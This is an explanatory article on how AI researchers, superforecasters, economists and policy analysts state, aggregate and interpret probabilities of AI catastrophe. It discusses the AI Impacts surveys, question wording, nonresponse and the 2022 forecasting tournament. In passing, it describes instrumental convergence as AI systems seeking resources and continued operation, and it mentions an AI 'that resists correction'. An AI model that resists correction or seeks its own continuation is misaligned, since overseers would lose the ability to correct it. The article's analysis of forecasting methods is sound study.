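# How machine learning researchers, superforecasters, economists and policy analysts state and read probabilities of AI risk

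## What a stated probability of AI risk is, and why two of them can differ

Since the 2010s, researchers have asked people how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to do great harm. Some questions concern human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which researchers call existential catastrophe. Others concern deaths on an enormous scale, or economic measures such as growth and employment. People answer with figures ("5%") or phrases ("unlikely"), which journalists, officials and campaigners repeat. In conversation, people call such a figure P(doom), the probability that AI ends in disaster, usually without giving a date or agreeing on what counts as disaster.

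A stated probability is the number or word a person gives for how likely an event is. Their belief may be vaguer or lower than that, or about a slightly different event, and a reader may interpret the statement in yet another way. So when one group's figure is ten times another's, the two groups may or may not disagree about AI.

### Who gives the numbers

Machine learning researchers build and study AI systems, and surveyors find them through their publications. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the research group's recurring survey, says her team wrote to every author it could find from six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). Researchers qualify by having published a paper, whether or not they have a record of forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, counts direct knowledge of technical progress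 as the strength of such surveys, but warns that they may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field.

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs many of the studies in this area, uses the term for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. The questions they forecast were mostly geopolitical and shorter-term. Superforecasters can come from any profession, including economics and programming.

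Economists are seldom asked directly about extinction. They forecast growth, productivity or the share of adults in work, and they often answer with a range. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited economists who work on AI or technological change, along with well-known economists such as Nobel laureates, for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). In that study, an 80% credible interval is the range that a forecaster thinks has an 80% probability of containing the true value.

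Policy analysts write graded judgements for decision-makers. The most formal system is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. An analyst who expresses a likelihood must use one of seven terms, each with a percentage range, from "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%) and "unlikely" (20–45%) up to "almost certain" (95–99%). The scale was not designed for AI risk and fits it badly, because one in a thousand is below the lowest range and 5% is on the border between two terms. ODNI also separates likelihood from confidence, meaning how good the analyst thinks the evidence is, and forbids combining the two in one sentence.

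These labels overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute counted staff of AI-policy think tanks among the "AI experts" in its economic study. Forecasting studies often use the term "domain expert", which means only that the organisers chose someone for their knowledge of the subject, here usually AI or AI safety.

### What the number means

A probability for an event that can happen only once has to be subjective, a degree of belief, because nobody can rerun the next fifty years many times and count the disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains the standard way to define a degree of belief, by the betting price a person regards as fair. Someone at 5% thinks £5 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens, whether or not they ever buy one. The ticket has a flaw when the event is extinction, since nobody would be left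 to collect.

On the strictest subjective view, people need only make their probabilities obey the laws of probability and revise them properly when evidence arrives. One person can then hold 0.1% and another 50% without either being irrational. Judging whose numbers are better requires a further standard, usually calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gives the textbook case that about 30% of the events to which a forecaster assigns 30% should occur. Likewise, 80% intervals should contain the true value about 80% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because a weather forecaster who announced the long-run frequency of rain every day would be calibrated without helping anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

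The Brier score asks for more. For yes/no questions it is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability on question $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 5% forecast costs 0.0025 if nothing happens and 0.9025 if the event occurs. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score for the US Weather Bureau, and summed over every outcome, rain and no rain, so his original version runs from 0 to 2 where the modern one runs from 0 to 1.

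The Brier score is designed so that forecasters can't game it. Suppose someone believes the chance is $q$ but states $p$. Their expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term doesn't depend on $p$, and the first is zero only when $p = q$, so they get the lowest expected score by stating what they believe. The formula also shows why a good score need not be near zero. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) rebuts the belief that it must be. If the chance of rain really is 30% every day, a forecaster who knows this and says so will still average 0.21.

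A forecast can be scored only if someone can determine the outcome, $y$. The resolution criterion is the rule that decides whether the forecast event has happened. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), respondents forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured on a named public benchmark that anyone can look up. "AI goes badly for humanity" has no resolution criterion, and even a well-defined extinction question will produce no usable score.

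### Four sources of a gap

The simplest reason two probabilities differ is that people believe different things about the same event. Testing for this means asking both groups the same question, with identical wording, dates and answer boxes, at about the same time. Even a few weeks can matter. During the 2026 survey just mentioned, the benchmark's owners added a new model shortly before the survey closed, so early and late respondents had different information. If a gap persists when the question is fixed, that is good evidence of real disagreement, but not proof, because two professions can read the same sentence differently.

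Two stated probabilities of AI risk often differ because the same phrase can refer to different events, dates or conditions. Forecasting studies commonly define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which at today's population means over 800 million people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI experts, "catastrophic" begins at about one million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, so an event that killed nobody could qualify. Extinction is a far stricter threshold than either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a disaster killing billions would not meet the biological definition of extinction if anyone survived, and that readers learn little from a probability without its time span and assumptions.

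A forecaster's probability of a disaster depends on the period it covers. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is a constant 0.1% should give a probability of about 1% for the next ten years and about 9.5% for the next hundred. The probability also depends on whether the forecast is conditional, meaning that it assumes something else happens first, such as very rapid AI progress by 2030. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and disaster a 20% chance if it comes and none otherwise, can truthfully say "20%" as a conditional forecast or "2%" as an unconditional one. Reports for policymakers include both kinds. A single paragraph of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has forecasts of faster AI progress with no condition attached and a forecast that assumes AI already beats human researchers on month-long projects.

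To test how wording affects stated probabilities, AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one of three versions of a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One version asks about AI advances in general, one about humans failing to control AI, and one about the next hundred years only. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording. The answers can also be checked for consistency, since a risk within a hundred years cannot exceed the same risk over all time, and one route to extinction cannot be more likely than all routes together. Before the survey goes out, AI Impacts also has test respondents think aloud while answering, which can reveal that they have a different event in mind from the one intended.

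Stated probabilities can also differ because people have different answering habits. Some round to the nearest five or ten. Some write 50% when they mean that they have no idea. Some write 5% for anything that seems small but real, and would struggle to say whether they meant one in twenty or one in ten thousand. Researchers can expose these habits by asking some respondents for a percentage and others for "1 in how many?", or by offering ranges to tick instead of an empty box. Grace doubts that rounding explains answers of 5%. She argues that a person whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt bound to enter a whole number, would type 0 or 1. That is a fair reply to the worry about whole numbers, but a weaker one to the possibility that many people have no settled guess below 1% until the format prompts them to form one. Grace also notes that if answers do fall when the format changes, the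 fall does not establish which format came closer to what people believe.

Finally, the audience may misread a number that the forecaster meant exactly. ODNI makes analysts responsible for ensuring that customers receive the intended message. Intelligence analysts mostly express probabilities in words. Dhami (2018) warns that, because agencies build on each other's reporting, one misunderstanding of uncertainty can compound into later errors. A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, recalls that a tiny percentage used the official scale. The same writer interprets "quite unlikely" as under 30%, a cutoff near the middle of ODNI's range for "unlikely". Numerical forecasts can also be misread, as when a headline shortens "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction". Forecasters can test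 for misreadings by showing readers the sentence and having them write down the event, date and probability they took from it.

Comparisons between separate studies usually combine all of these differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public debate at Harvard, which used a lightly edited AI Impacts question and got a very different result from AI Impacts. The paper lists possible reasons: the audience chose to attend, the question included the added word "unimpeded", respondents ticked ranges instead of giving their own numbers, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. Any one of these might account for a gap, but because they all changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

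### From many answers to one figure

Two groups' probabilities can also differ because the groups' answers were combined in different ways, and the choice of method can matter more than any disagreement between the groups. Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is about 13%. The geometric mean of odds is about 3.5%. To calculate it, turn each probability into odds, $p/(1-p)$, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9, then multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back into a probability. A reader who saw 13% in one article and 3.5% in another would think that two groups disagreed by a factor of nearly four, although both figures summarize the same five answers.

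Changing one answer at a time shows what each method responds to.

| Five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 0% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |

The mean barely changes if the lowest answer is one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The geometric mean of odds changes much more, and a single answer of zero makes it zero whatever the other answers are. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, had to drop this method when he reworked AI Impacts' data because some answers were zero. More generally, he advises using it only where the extreme answers should be taken at face value.

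Forecasters disagree about how to combine several probabilities into one. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain mean because decisions depend on probabilities. If one adviser puts a disaster at 1% and another at one in a billion, and we can't tell which is right, the sensible figure to plan on is about 0.5%. The essay also shows that the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Three experts with different views on which of three outcomes will occur, one of which must, can end up with pooled probabilities of 32.5% each. A commenter replied with the example of a lottery. If nine people put a ticket's chance of winning at one in a hundred million and a tenth says one in ten, the mean is about one in a hundred, and the ticket looks like a bargain. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean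 of odds by default and the median where badly calibrated outliers are likely, along with publishing the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. For AI risk, where answers can differ by several powers of ten, the percentiles are probably the most useful part of that advice.

### Why small probabilities need ratios

Forecasts of 0.1% and 1% differ by 0.9 percentage points, as do forecasts of 50% and 50.9%, but the first gap is a much larger disagreement. Moving someone from 0.1% to 1% takes evidence about ten times as likely to appear if the disaster is coming as if it is not, while moving someone from 50% to 50.9% takes evidence only 1.04 times as likely. The expected death toll also rises tenfold between 0.1% and 1%, from 800,000 to eight million for an event that would kill 800 million people. Someone asking how far apart two forecasters are would therefore want the ratio of their probabilities.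 A government comparing two policies would want the difference in percentage points, because cutting a risk from 10% to 9% prevents as many expected deaths as cutting it from 1% to zero.

The Brier score depends on differences between probabilities, so the ratio between two small ones usually has little effect on it. If an event's true rate is 1%, a forecaster who always says 0.01% will score worse than one who says 1% by only about 0.0001 on average. The average penalty for saying 40% when the true rate is 50% is a hundred times as large. *The problem with the Brier score* gives a clearer example, in which an event happens one time in ten and a forecaster who says "never" gets a better score than one who says 25%.

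A superforecaster's high rank on ordinary questions therefore gives little information about whether they can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a paper on testing AI systems as forecasters, gives an example with 100 questions, half of them coin-flips and half about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who calls every rare event correctly but knows nothing about the coin-flips has an average score of about 0.125. Another, with some insight into the coin-flips but none into the rare events, averages about 0.1 and ranks higher, since lower scores are better.

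## Surveys of AI researchers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 announcing that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those in the two earlier rounds, so changes in the answers should reflect changes in opinion or in who answered.

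The pool of respondents changed between surveys. In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) took part. In 2022 the group surveyed researchers from the same two conferences and got 738 responses (about 17%). In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and 2,778 people responded (about 15%). Comparing 2022 with 2023 is therefore fair only if researchers at the added venues have similar views to those at the original two. The 2016 survey gives some reason for caution. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that its respondents from Asia expected machines to match people at every task decades sooner than respondents from North America did, so a pooled date depends partly on where the respondents come from.

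The 2024 round surveyed 1,580 researchers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. The subtitle sums up the 2024 answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the 2023 dates below, which record opinion in October 2023, are probably later than the dates researchers would give now. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also scored several groups against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little. The 2023 round is still useful because its randomised wordings show how much researchers' answers depend on how a question is worded.

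### Four ways to ask about extinction

Everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For one of them, which AI Impacts has asked since 2016, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2016 the median answers, from best outcome to worst, were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to only 80% because each median was calculated separately. In 2023 the median for "extremely bad" was again 5%. An even split, the easiest answer for someone with no opinion, would have put 20% on that outcome, so the typical respondent had at least moved well away from an even split.

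*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of a 2023 survey. The survey also asked about extinction or severe disempowerment, and randomly assigned respondents one of three wordings of that question.

| What causes the disaster, and by when | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 10% | 19.4% |
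| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Respondents were randomly assigned a wording, so the wording caused the median in the middle row to double. The groups' answers, taken together, also fail the consistency check. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction (people could also deliberately use it to kill), yet respondents gave it a higher probability than extinction from AI in general. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

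A likely explanation is that "human inability to control" describes a specific route to disaster, whereas the general wording leaves respondents to think of the routes themselves, and they may forget some. In that case the 5% is too low, because it leaves out dangers that respondents would have counted if reminded. But the specific wording may equally have made one danger seem more likely than respondents would judge it on reflection, in which case the 10% is too high. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, so neither median should be treated as the researchers' real view.

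The 100-year limit made little difference. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean fell by less than two percentage points. Respondents may have ignored the date, but the similar answers are not necessarily a mistake. A researcher who expects machines to outperform people at everything by mid-century could reasonably think that nearly all the danger lies within 100 years.

The means are all much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction. A journalist can accurately write that the typical researcher says 5%, that the average is 16%, or that up to half of researchers say 10% or more, and each version would give readers quite a different impression of the same survey.

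Researchers who give a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes from AI, such as human extinction, are often optimistic about it overall, so a reader who takes that figure as a sign of pessimism is probably mistaken. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. They made up about a third of all respondents. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts concludes that there are few confident optimists or pessimists, and that high hopes and serious worries usually go together.

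Some critics object that only part of the sample answered any one extinction question. Only 1,321 people, fewer than half of the respondents, saw the general wording. Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that answers about the next 100 years also count towards the general claim, and that everyone answered the question with five outcomes. Three of the four questions produced a median of 5%, and the other produced 10%. She takes this as evidence that the finding does not depend on a particular wording.

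Her argument answers the complaint that one badly written question produced the headline, but it is weaker as evidence that researchers hold a settled belief near 5%. All four questions mention extinction and ask for percentages, so any bias those features cause, including a preference for round numbers such as 5 and 10, would affect all the answers. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% both in 2016, when few people outside the field had used a language model, and in October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers may have had a stable opinion that seven years of rapid progress gave them no reason to change, or 5% may be what many people write for a risk that they take seriously but have not tried to estimate. Repeating the same questions cannot show which explanation is right.

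### Dates that move with the question

Wording had much larger effects on the same survey's timing questions, which AI Impacts put in two formats. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that the milestone would arrive within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with a definite view should give matching answers in either format, because both sets of answers are three points on the same curve.

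AI Impacts also described the arrival of human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which is defined by tasks. Others forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to outperform human workers in every occupation at lower cost. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data and published the raw answers, before any curve fitting. Their medians were as follows.

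| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

In the column for tasks, respondents asked for a year put the 50% point 20 years away, in 2043. Respondents asked for a chance gave 30% for the same 20 years, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years, in 2063. The event, sample and month were the same, so the question format moved the halfway date by two decades. The effect appears throughout the data. For the job of retail salesperson, the median answer among respondents asked for a chance was 50% by 2043, while about 85% of those asked for a year put the 50% point earlier.

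The gap may arise partly because the two formats give respondents different starting points. Someone asked "In how many years will the chance be 50%?" is led to assume that the chance will reach 50% and to estimate only the date, whereas someone asked "What is the chance within 20 years?" can answer "none". *Thousands of AI Authors* combined the two formats, which is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows which is closer to what respondents believe. Its headline date therefore lies between the two groups' answers, and a different mix of formats would have changed it.

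The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger. The raw medians for a 50% chance are 20 years for every task and 70 years for every occupation. After fitting and pooling, the paper's dates are 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption, and a job is made up of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too. Full automation of labor should then come no later than high-level machine intelligence, so by this argument the later date for occupations needs explaining.

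The survey team does not know what accounts for the difference, and the questions differed in more than the definition. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents forecast when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably led them to give a later date for automating all jobs. People asked about "every task" had no such prompt and may have pictured tasks that computers already do well. Because each respondent was randomly assigned one set of questions, the set as a whole must have caused the gap, but the design does not show how much came from the definition, the assumption about science or the order of the questions.

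Something similar probably happens in conversation. Two researchers who argue over whether human-level AI is 25 or 90 years away may have the same expectations about machines, with one thinking of tasks and the other of jobs. Adamczewski found that people had reported the earlier date, for tasks, far more widely than the later one, for occupations, although the survey team gave them equal prominence.

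Many researchers, then, have no firm estimate of timing, since the random groups would otherwise have given similar answers. Their answers are still informative. Under both question formats and both definitions, respondents rated human-level AI more likely in later decades than in earlier ones. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date moved earlier by 13 years under the task definition and by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116, under the occupation definition. A survey with consistent wording can detect such a change in opinion even if the date itself depends on the phrasing.

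### From answers to a curve

Each respondent gives three points, but readers want a single curve that gives the chance for every year. Adamczewski's reanalysis shows how each choice in constructing that curve affects the date.

The first step is to draw a curve through each person's three points. Earlier analyses used the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and so can pass exactly through two points but not usually three. They chose the curve that minimised the squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities. Like the Brier score, this measure treats an error near 100% as small even when the ratio of the odds is huge. One respondent thought that an event was 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared error is only about 0.01, but the curve reduces the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in five thousand. Adamczewski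 instead drew flexible curves that go through all three points. He is highly confident that this method is better, but it barely changes the combined result, because errors in individual curves mostly cancel out over hundreds of people.

The next step, pooling the curves, matters more. Earlier analyses took the mean of everyone's probabilities in each year, while Adamczewski took the median. An invented example shows why this choice can move a date by centuries. Suppose that for some early year eight researchers say 1% and two say 60%. The mean is about 13% and the median is 1%, so the mean makes the event look closer. If six researchers say 95% and four say 2% for a later year, the mean is 58% and the median is 95%, so the mean makes the event look further away. Researchers are similarly divided about when every occupation will be automated. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large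 cluster with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. Even for 2500, when a majority think it almost certain, a sizeable minority give much lower probabilities, which reduces the mean.

Averaging respondents' answers in years does not give a useful estimate, because some typed enormous numbers. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labor is about 784,000.

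Adamczewski also combined the task and occupation answers into one estimate and showed the spread of individual opinion around it. His results compare with those from the earlier method as follows.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, every task | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Earlier method, every occupation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, tasks and occupations together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

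His rerun of the earlier method gives 2110 for the occupation median, six years before the date in the paper. The 80% date for occupations falls from 2843 to 2103 in the combined curve, largely because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the sceptics' answers are. The combined curve also looks more certain than the ones it replaces, with only 55 years between its 20% and 80% points. This narrow spread is partly an artefact, because a median always gives a more concentrated distribution than a mean on these questions, however certain respondents are of their own answers.

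He has very high confidence that showing the range of responses is an improvement, moderate confidence in combining the two definitions, and very low confidence in using the median, even though it has a large effect on the numbers. The combined date of 2073 is also open to objection because no respondent was thinking of "all tasks or occupations". Combining the answers averages out the effect of wording if the two questions describe the same event, but otherwise the result is not a forecast of either event.

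The spread of answers is more informative than any of these dates. A quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For 2103, the middle half of answers ran from 25% to 100%. Researchers in one field, answering in the same month, therefore differed as much as many of the professions whose disagreements attract attention. For this reason, Adamczewski advises against reporting the 50% date alone and prefers to give two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

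### The researchers who did not reply

About 85% of the people AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey did not take part. When Grace (2024) presented the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that many AI researchers are not very worried about AI, and that these researchers may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. If so, the results overstate the field's concern.

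Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined a survey invitation after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the viewpoint of people already worried about existential risk. People who refuse for this reason are likely to give that risk a low probability, so refusals like his would raise the median among those who respond.

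Grace and her co-authors had expected the problem. They paid respondents and limited how much people could learn about the survey's content before agreeing to take it. Payment helps because it attracts people who have no strong feelings about the subject. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is less reassuring, because comparing response rates can reveal a sample with too many students or too few people from one region, but not whether the worried members of a group replied more often than the bored ones. Detecting that would require learning what non-respondents think, for example by sending a random sample of them repeated invitations with a much larger payment.

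The median for everyone invited could be lower than the median for those who replied. At least half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, but 85% of the people invited did not reply. If only a quarter of those nonrespondents would have put the risk that high, the share among everyone invited would be about 29%, and the median for the whole group would be below 5%. The median would stay at 5% or more only if at least half of the nonrespondents also put the risk that high. If none did, the share would still be about 7.5% of those invited, which is well over a thousand published researchers.

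The claim that the median AI researcher thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction is a plausible estimate with an unknown error, while the claim that more than a thousand AI researchers put the chance at 5% or higher is close to a fact about what people wrote down. The second claim is enough to refute anyone who says that only outsiders worry about extinction, but it doesn't establish that the field as a whole is more worried than some other profession. Non-response could account for part of such a gap, and so could differences between the questions if the two groups weren't asked the same one.

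The survey also cannot show whether the researchers are right. The probability of extinction depends on the technology they study and on how governments, companies and armies behave over decades.

### Other samples of people who know about AI

Surveys that recruit in other ways give very different impressions of expert opinion. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the centre's article about the answers, suggests that they are not. This survey and AI Impacts' may well both describe the same researchers accurately, because a person can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about something that is already happening. More than half of AI Impacts' 2023 respondents thought that AI's effect on misinformation deserved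 substantial or extreme concern, and at least a third said the same of each of the survey's eleven harmful scenarios. UCL's open question shows what comes to mind first, but it does not measure how likely people think other dangers are. AI Impacts' questions ask about extinction directly, including of people who might not have thought of it.

By contrast, a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety found a median risk estimate of 25%, five times the figure from the researchers surveyed in 2023. Most people choose that career because they think the risk is high, so the result is weak evidence of what a neutral expert would conclude after studying the same arguments. It does give a fair idea of what policymakers will hear if they consult only safety specialists.

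Whether experts have studied the arguments seems to affect how concerned they are. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asking about their opinions and their familiarity with ideas from AI safety. Their answers fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may be unable to control. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and continued operation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

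Field's survey questioned experts at only one point in time, so it can't show whether unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts makes experts less worried or whether experts who find the subject implausible don't spend time learning the concepts. People who worry about AI tend to favor the first explanation. Testing it would require teaching the concepts to a random half of a group of experts and comparing the two halves' probabilities afterwards. The survey's two clusters, experts who think of AI as a tool and experts who think of it as an agent, also help interpret AI Impacts' results. An expert who thinks of a tool may read "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a description of an accident or a careless operator, while one who thinks of an agent imagines a system that resists correction. They would then be giving probabilities for different events.

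Interviews can uncover differences like this because the interviewer can ask what someone meant. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier AI companies about a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI more quickly. In a 2016 AI Impacts survey, 29% of respondents thought the argument for such an explosion was more than 60% likely to be broadly correct, and half thought it was at most 40% likely. The researchers interviewed for the 2026 paper were still divided over whether an explosion will happen, when, and how dangerous it would be. Interviews with 25 chosen people cannot show what share of the field holds each view, so they do not update the survey's percentages.

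The audience at the Harvard debate gave by far the highest figures. Before the event, the median answer to its version of the AI Impacts extinction question was in the range 40–60%, and the mean was 50.5%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* calculated the mean by counting each answer as the midpoint of its range. This makes the mean imprecise, but it doesn't affect which range people chose, so it can't explain the gap between the medians. Some of the gap could come from the list of ranges, if people took the middle of the list for a moderate answer. Self-selection probably explains more, since a debate about whether AI will destroy humanity draws people who already find the idea credible. The audience's answers are therefore not a reliable guide to what students, the public or experts in general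 believe.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The closest earlier figures come from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, described in The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*. About 35% of researchers in that survey preferred slower progress, roughly as many preferred faster progress, and 27% were content with the current pace. Those who wanted AI to go "much faster" (15.6%) outnumbered those who wanted it "much slower" by three to one.

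The surveys asked different questions, so the rise from about a third to more than half in three years may not reflect a change in opinion. AI Impacts asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and the slowest answer offered was "much slower". The other question was about a policy of slowing or stopping frontier development, which is easier for someone in the field to support because it leaves ordinary AI research alone. A real change of that size would be large, and one would expect it if researchers had been surprised by how quickly AI improved.

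Readers also cannot infer a researcher's probability of extinction from their policy preference. A researcher who puts it at 1% might want a halt to AI development because they find that risk intolerable when everyone's life is at stake, while another who puts it at 20% might oppose a halt because they expect careful companies to stop and careless ones to continue.

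## The 2022 tournament between superforecasters and domain experts

AI Impacts surveyed only researchers, so its results cannot show how researchers differ from people with a record of accurate forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute gave superforecasters and domain experts the same questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants estimated the chances that AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers would kill a large share of humanity or nearly all of it, and then tried to change one another's minds. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reported that participants disagreed widely and converged very little.

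### Participants and payments

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who helped run the tournament, explained its design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had looked for systematic estimates of existential risks and found only scattered ones. The most quoted figures were the philosopher Toby Ord's own guesses, from a table in his book *The Precipice*.

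To find experts, the organisers contacted university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Analysts sorted them by publications and work history and picked 80: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear war, 9 on climate, and 15 who study long-run risks in general. The other 89 participants were superforecasters. (Some of the institute's later summaries swap these totals.) Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, meaning people who could be reached and were willing to give months to the project. AI Impacts surveyed a defined list of authors, 15% of whom responded. The tournament's experts were not drawn from such a list, so nobody knows what larger population their median describes.

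The forecasting had four stages. Participants first gave probabilities alone. They then joined teams, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote out their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words. Everyone answered the main questions about each risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

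The organisers paid for accuracy and persuasion. They set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on short-run forecasts and a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards honest answers. Teammates also voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners got cash prizes. Neither payment works for a question about 2100, because few people will think harder today for a small payment at the end of the century.

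### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. They proposed reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used for its long-run questions. Each participant gave their own probability and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. The organisers scored those predictions, which they could check as soon as the answers were in.

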